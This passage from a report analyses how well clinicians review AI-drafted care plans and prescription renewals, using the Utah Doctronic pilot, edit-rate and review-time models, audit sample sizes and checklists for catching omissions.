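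The 65 renewals matter most for safety because the software, working alone, would have sent them to the pharmacy without the extra information. An example would be a request to renew spironolactone without a recent potassium result.

The 655 agreements are harder to interpret because the physicians judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state office considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. Without that record, a physician could agree with a renewal because the patient had not reported a falling eGFR and the software had not recorded one.

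The reviewers worked for Doctronic, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and the sample was small. Utah has begun an independent review. Doctronic rated the risk in cases where its software and the physicians disagreed, and none exceeded "minor-to-moderate". Those ratings can't reveal errors that the software and the physicians both made, because they agreed in those cases.

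In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked for the pilot to stop. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every refill. This is more reassuring if the physicians review carefully, but their rate of agreement with the AI can't show whether they do. The reported results don't include review times.

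Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic physician will remain the named prescriber even when the software decides alone, so an auditor will need another record to tell a physician-reviewed prescription renewal from an automatic one. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots with three more companies and the involvement of two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health.

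### Good drafts or weak review

None of these deployments reports both how long reviewers spent on each AI-written plan and how often they signed it unedited. Even with both figures, a hospital would struggle to interpret a low edit rate. Reviewers make few edits when drafts are good, and also when they don't look closely. The rate depends on three quantities:

edit rate = *f* × *d* + (1 − *f*) × *s*

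Here *f* is the share of drafted items that are faulty, *d* is the share of faulty items that the reviewer corrects, and *s* is the share of sound items that the reviewer changes anyway. Dartmouth's comparison between clinicians suggests that *s* can be large. Many combinations of *f*, *d* and *s* give the same override rate. The invented Clinics A and C both overrode 10% of items, but *f* was 10% and *d* was 80% at Clinic A, while *f* was 30% and *d* was 27% at Clinic C. The formula leaves out omissions, which reviewers correct by adding items.

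Logged review time is a poor measure of attention, so it helps only at the extremes, such as when a clinician signs a plan two seconds after opening it. Patient outcomes are not sensitive enough for most hospitals to use. Researchers in Kenya found that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

Other data would separate the two explanations:

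| Data to collect | If the drafts are good | If the review is weak |
|---|---|---|
| A second clinician's check of unedited items | Few faults | Many faults |
| Clinical importance of each edit | Few important faults to correct; most of them corrected | Mostly wording changed; important faults left in |
| Edits after a change to a worse model | Edits increase | Edits barely change |
| The reviewer's own list of essential items, written before opening the draft | The draft already has nearly all of them | The list has items that the draft and the usual signed plans lack |

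The last row is based on the Nigerian study, in which a record of the health worker's own plan made it possible to see what the software changed. Asking reviewers to write a full plan each time would defeat the purpose of a draft. A hospital could instead ask for a short list in a small random sample of cases, though reviewers who know they are in the sample may take more care than usual.

The second clinician's check gives the most direct answer, and it doesn't need a large sample. If that clinician read 300 randomly chosen unedited items at each invented hospital, about one would be faulty at the first hospital and 36 at the second, where review is weak. A clinician who caught only a third of the faulty items, much like the physicians who reviewed messages with planted errors, could still expect to find fewer than one at the first hospital and 12 at the second. To find omissions as well,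 the clinician would have to read the patient's record and the drug labels before opening the signed plan.

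## How much of a plan can be checked in the time available

A reviewer who changes nothing in a plan may have been careless or may have had only three minutes to review it. None of the deployments reported how long each review took, but researchers have timed similar work. Those timings and a few assumptions are enough to estimate how much of a plan a reviewer can check before signing.

### A model of review time

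Suppose a plan contains *N* statements that a reviewer could check, and each check takes *t* minutes. If the reviewer has *T* minutes, the share of the plan they cover is:

*c* = *T* ÷ (*N* × *t*), up to a maximum of 1

Let *f* be the share of statements that are faulty, as in the formula for the edit rate, and let *q* be the chance that the reviewer notices a fault in a statement they check. If the reviewer is equally likely to check any statement, the expected number of faults they miss is:

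missed = *N* × *f* × (1 − *c* × *q*)

A fault can therefore survive because the reviewer never reached it or because they read it and missed it. The physicians in Biro's experiment corrected about a third of the faulty drafts, but that figure is the share of the text they checked (*c*) multiplied by the share of faults they noticed in the text they checked (*q*). If they properly checked only half of the text, they noticed about two-thirds of the faults in that half. Omissions need a separate calculation because they leave no statement to check.

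### How long it takes to read the chart

Reviewers don't have time to read the whole record. *Call me Dr Ishmael* counted the earlier notes available to clinicians at 730,968 emergency department visits. The median chart grew from five notes and 1,735 words in 2006 to 359 notes and 58,662 words in 2022. Adults in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* read silently at 252 words a minute. At that speed, the median 2022 chart would take almost four hours to read, and a quarter of the charts would take more than ten.

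A reviewer could read only the notes from the last hospital stay. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, a selection of those notes averaged 5,598 words per patient, or 22 minutes of reading. The discharge summary alone averaged 2,310 words, or nine minutes.

Physicians given a long chart read very little of it. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, Emén, Torsvik and colleagues (2026) logged how 29 physicians reviewed the records of three real patients, which ran from 997 to 3,050 pages. On average, the physicians took 24 minutes and 20 seconds to review a record and write a summary and follow-up plan. They opened about eight original notes per patient and otherwise relied on summaries, most of which a physician had prepared in advance. They worked without interruptions, which a ward physician can't count on.

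### How many minutes clinicians have

*Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* reports on 211 observed visits at the US Veterans Health Administration. In-person visits lasted 23.9 minutes on average, and clinicians spent 35% of that time, about eight minutes, in the electronic health record. They spent most of those eight minutes writing notes and reviewing the chart.

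*Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2025) reports system-log data from outpatient clinics at NYU Langone Health. Before the clinics introduced an AI summary tool, 17 clinicians averaged 3 minutes and 22 seconds of chart review per visit. The six slowest averaged 5:58 and the other 11 averaged 1:57. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* found a similar average for US physicians, 1.1 hours of chart review per eight hours of scheduled patient time, which is 3.3 minutes per visit if visits last 24 minutes.

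Reviewing a plan that arrives between visits competes for time with test results and messages. The same physicians spent 0.8 hours on their inboxes per eight scheduled hours, so reviewing four plans at 12 minutes each would take all of that time. According to *System-Level Factors and Time Spent on Electronic Health Records*, primary care physicians were already spending a median of 36.2 minutes per visit on the record in 2021, and 6.2 minutes per visit on after-hours work.

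Researchers have also timed clinicians editing AI-drafted notes, with widely varying results:

- Orthopaedic physicians in *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* averaged 55 seconds per note.
- Clinicians in a simulation cited by *For the record* averaged 4.5 minutes.
- Revision took 15.2% of the consultation in the primary care study *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*.
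- Emergency clinicians in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* spent a median of 19.2 minutes actively editing an AI-assisted note, and 18.4 minutes on a conventional one.

Clinicians who have just seen the patient can check a visit note partly from memory. Memory helps less with a care plan based on months of records.

### How physicians sign home-health plans

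The closest measured equivalent to signing an AI-generated care plan is a physician signing a home-care plan written without AI. Before Medicare pays for skilled nursing or therapy at home, a physician or other permitted practitioner must certify a plan of care. A nurse or therapist from the home-care agency writes the plan, usually on a form called the CMS-485.

Boyd, Leff and colleagues (2018), in *Interactions Between Physicians and Skilled Home Health Care Agencies*, surveyed a national random sample of physicians, mostly in primary care. Of those who replied, 47% said they spent less than a minute reviewing the form before signing it, and 21% said at least two minutes. About 80% said they rarely or never changed an order. These figures are the physicians' own estimates, and only 53% of those contacted replied. Physicians who skim the form may have been less willing to answer or to admit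 it, so the true review times could be shorter.

In a 2018 interview with Alex Smith on the GeriPal podcast, Cynthia Boyd said that the form is typically four or five pages of very small print, with the drugs in no clinically meaningful order. Assuming four pages hold 1,200 words, one reading would take almost five minutes, so a physician who signs within a minute would have read about a fifth of the form at most. Eric Widera, the podcast's co-host, admitted that he had signed that quickly himself.

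AMA's *How should physicians sign home care plan of care recertifications?* explains that one signature can cover all the pages because Medicare doesn't require one on each. Payment seems to make some difference to the time spent. Among physicians who billed for certifying plans, 40% spent less than a minute, versus 55% of those who didn't bill. Physicians who take the task more seriously may also be more likely to bill for it.

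Physicians were therefore signing plans quickly before AI drafts existed, and a hospital that introduces these drafts shouldn't assume that its physicians used to read plans closely. The low rate of changes could reflect good plans or weak review, as it could with AI drafts.

### The heart failure patient's plan

The heart failure patient's plan has eight items. If each has three checkable statements, the reviewer has 24 to check (*N* = 24). For metformin, for example, the reviewer has to check that her kidney function and other illnesses don't rule out the drug, that the dose is right and that she isn't allergic to it. A total of 24 is plausible for a short document. In the VeriFact study, Chung and colleagues found a median of 28 single-fact statements in AI-written hospital summaries with a median length of 164 words.

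Reading 164 words takes about 40 seconds, but checking them takes far longer. The clinicians in that study averaged about 2.4 minutes per statement. They had never met the patients and had to search a PDF of the notes, so a ward physician should be faster. The table also shows coverage at two assumed speeds, 30 seconds and one minute per statement.

| Time available | Covered at 30 seconds each | Covered at 1 minute each | Covered at 2.4 minutes each |
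|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute (longer than nearly half of physicians spend on a home-health plan) | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 3:22 (chart review per visit at NYU Langone) | 28% | 14% | 6% |
| 7:08 (reading a simulated record) | 59% | 30% | 12% |
| 24:20 (reviewing a complex chart and writing a plan) | 100% | 100% | 42% |

The third row uses the median time clinicians took to read and absorb a simulated primary care record in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*. Individual times ranged from 1 minute 25 seconds to 20 minutes. A full check of the patient's plan would take 12, 24 or 58 minutes, depending on the speed.

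Suppose that one of the 24 statements is faulty, that the reviewer has 3:22 and needs 30 seconds per statement, and that *q* is 80% (also assumed). The expected number of faults missed per plan is 1 − 0.28 × 0.8, or 0.78, so 78 out of 100 such plans would still contain the fault after review. With *q* at 50%, the number would be 86. If the reviewer noticed every fault in the statements they checked, it would be 72.

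Doubling the time to 6:44 would reduce the number of faulty plans left from 78 to 55. When time is this short, extra minutes help more than extra vigilance. Once the reviewer can cover the whole plan, the number left depends only on *q*. It is 20 when *q* is 80% and 50 when *q* is 50%.

### Which checks to do first

These figures assume that the reviewer picks statements at random. A reviewer with 3:22 can do better by starting with the checks that could prevent the most harm: drugs, doses, allergies and monitoring. At 30 seconds per check, the two approaches compare as follows for the heart failure patient:

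| Time elapsed | Reading from the top | Starting with the new drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Has checked two statements about spironolactone | Has checked whether her kidneys and other illnesses allow each new drug; can catch the metformin |
| 2 minutes | Has started on furosemide | Has compared the drugs with her allergy list and asked what tests spironolactone needs; can catch the missing potassium test |
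| 3:22 | Is partway through the first check on metformin | Has checked the tests for metformin and one of the two doses |
| 12 minutes | Has checked all 24 statements; nothing has pointed to the missing test | Has time for most of the remaining items |

At one minute per check, the second reviewer would still reach the metformin but would run out of time before the potassium test.

The reader who starts at the top comes close to catching the metformin only because this plan lists the drugs first. If it began with goals and appointments and put the three drugs last, the first metformin check would end after 11 minutes. Developers could help by putting new drugs at the top. Physicians in the home-health survey asked for similar changes, namely larger print, shorter orders and highlighting of the key clinical information (I.M. Matters, *Improvements needed in communication between physicians,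 home health care workers*, 2018).

More generally, a reviewer gets the most from limited time by ranking checks according to

*f* × *h* × *q* ÷ *t*

where *h* is the harm the fault would cause and *f* is now the chance that this particular statement is faulty. A quick check of a low-harm item can rank higher than its harm alone would suggest. The sodium limit takes seconds to confirm, so it may be worth checking before a lengthy search for the source of a minor diagnosis.

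Software may help to estimate *f*. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an AI checker had accepted and found five wrong. The error rate was 27.3% for claims on which AI judges had disagreed and 2.2% for randomly chosen ones. The first figure is imprecise, since it would fit three errors in 11 claims, but the gap is large enough that it is sensible for reviewers to focus on claims where the judges disagree. All five errors were small. One gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats a minute instead of 170, which a reviewer could easily overlook even when checking that line.

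If reviewers check in order of harm and all stop after the drugs, nobody checks the home nursing or the cardiology appointment, and faults there can go unnoticed for months. The ranking of harms may also be wrong, since a missed appointment can be serious for someone with heart failure. The experiments with planted errors didn't compare different orders of checking, so the advantage shown in the table is calculated rather than measured.

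### Finding omissions and asking the patient

The reviewer who read the plan from top to bottom didn't notice that the potassium test was missing, even after 12 minutes, because extra time only let them check more of what was in the plan. To find an omission, a reviewer needs a separate list, not drawn from the draft, of what the patient should have.

Let *M* be the number of things the plan wrongly leaves out, *l* the share of them that appear on the list, and *k* the chance that the reviewer notices a gap when comparing the plan with the list. The expected number of missed omissions is:

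*M* × (1 − *l* × *k*)

If the list covers 70% of the omissions and the reviewer notices 90% of those (both figures are assumed), 37% of the omissions remain. Without a list, the reviewer has to rely on memory.

Reviewers can sometimes rely on memory to check AI-written text. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports that clinicians added 18,140 words to 248 AI-written notes and deleted 2,274. They had been present at the consultations, so they knew what the software had left out. A physician who signs a discharge plan for a patient they met that morning may not know what the plan leaves out.

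Clinicians take too long to write a checklist for each patient in routine use. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians reported a median of 18 minutes per case to list what good documentation should contain, more than five times the 3 minutes 22 seconds available. A language model produced comparable lists for about two cents each, against $29.50 for a clinician's. However, if the same model drafted the plan, its list could leave out the same test that the plan did.

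A hospital can instead write a short checklist once for each high-risk drug, so that the reviewer can check for the potassium test in seconds. A standard checklist can't cover needs specific to one patient, such as transport to appointments when her husband can no longer drive her.

Software can do the comparison once people have decided which facts matter. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians listed the key facts for each hospital stay, and several language models voted on whether a summary contained them. The models' votes agreed with the majority of seven physicians with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The method can't detect when a summary omits a fact the clinicians didn't list.

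Some items, such as the walking goal, still need a conversation with the patient. She may also be the only person who knows that she uses a salt substitute, which would matter because many contain potassium. Physicians appear to value this kind of information. Those in Emén and colleagues' study spent 24% of their time on the page about the patient's circumstances and priorities, more than on any other page. The researchers had gathered part of that information by interviewing the patients.

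A reviewer who is with the patient may need only a minute to ask a few questions. But Boyd told Smith that, in earlier research, a third of Medicare patients had no evaluation visit with a physician during their home care. The physician who signs such a patient's plan may have no chance to ask the questions, so the visiting nurse would have to ask them.

### Auditing a sample of signed plans

Since reviewers can't check everything before signing, a hospital can estimate what they miss by having auditors fully check a random sample of signed plans. The auditors should first decide what counts as a serious error, such as one that could put the patient in hospital.

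If reviewers examine *n* plans and find no serious error, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of serious errors is about 3 ÷ *n*. This limit is the rate *r* at which the chance of finding no serious error in *n* plans, (1 − *r*)ⁿ, is 5%. After finding none in 300 plans, the hospital still can't rule out a rate of about 1%, which would mean about 100 patients a year if it signs 10,000 plans annually.

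This rule of three assumes that the auditors miss nothing. If they detect only a share *s* of serious errors, the limit rises to about 3 ÷ (*n* × *s*):

| Clean plans | Auditors find every serious error | They find half | They find a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Auditors have more time than reviewers, but they can still miss a lot. In the vendor preprint cited by *One note in three*, clinicians found errors in about a quarter as many notes as an automated reviewer did. If the automated reviewer was always right and auditors did no better than those clinicians, the limit after finding no faults in 300 plans would be 4%. A hospital can estimate *s*, the share of faulty plans its auditors catch, by mixing copies of old plans with known faults into the sample without telling the auditors which they are. This puts no patient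 at risk, unlike planting an error in a live plan.

The sample has to come from all signed plans, including those that nobody edited or complained about. It also has to cover the software version now in use, because 300 clean plans from the spring are weak evidence about a model the hospital installed in June. If auditors include more high-risk plans, they have to correct for this when calculating the overall error rate. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, five of the 100 claims were wrong, but the corrected estimate was 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

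A proper audit of 300 patients' plans would take 150 hours. Writing an independent list for each patient would take 90 hours at 18 minutes each, and checking 24 statements per plan at 30 seconds each would take another 60. Spread over a year, the audit would take about three hours a week. A large hospital could find that time more easily than the 2,000 hours needed to spend 12 extra minutes on each of 10,000 plans.

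### Where the model could mislead

The model treats statements as separate, but several may depend on one fact. If the software used the old eGFR of 52, the metformin order, the spironolactone dose and the timing of blood tests could all be wrong. Checking the current eGFR would then test all three, so the reviewer could check the plan in less time than the table shows.

Shared causes concentrate the same expected number of faults in fewer patients' plans. Suppose each of a plan's 24 statements has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the faults are independent, 38% of plans contain at least one. In the extreme case where all 24 statements go wrong together, only 2% of plans are faulty, each with 24 faults. Both cases average 48 faults per 100 plans, but a small audit could easily miss the second.

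Reviewers also need less time for patients they know. A family doctor who has treated the heart failure patient for ten years might need only ten seconds per statement and could cover 84% of the plan in 3 minutes 22 seconds. But familiarity may lower *q*. A doctor who remembers that her kidneys were fine in the spring might accept the metformin without looking up the new result.

The model does not include editing time, but editing may be a small part of the work. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted reports for Zhang and colleagues changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and still reported no clear time saving.

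Checking tools could change the figures more because software is much faster than people. *Artificial Authority* cites a study in which a language model took 22 seconds to rate a summary of a patient's record, while physicians took about ten minutes. The savings in clinics have been smaller so far. At NYU Langone, average chart review time fell by only 18 seconds per visit after clinicians received AI summaries, a difference that could be due to chance, and six of the 17 clinicians became slower. Five of the 22 clinicians in the pilot said they sometimes skipped the full notes because of the summary. One summary wrongly stated that a patient was not taking a blood thinner.

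Reading a tool's flags also takes some of the reviewer's time. The rule-based predecessor of CITE raised roughly 30 flags per encounter. At an assumed ten seconds each, reading them would take five minutes, so a reviewer with 3 minutes 22 seconds would run out of time before reading the plan.
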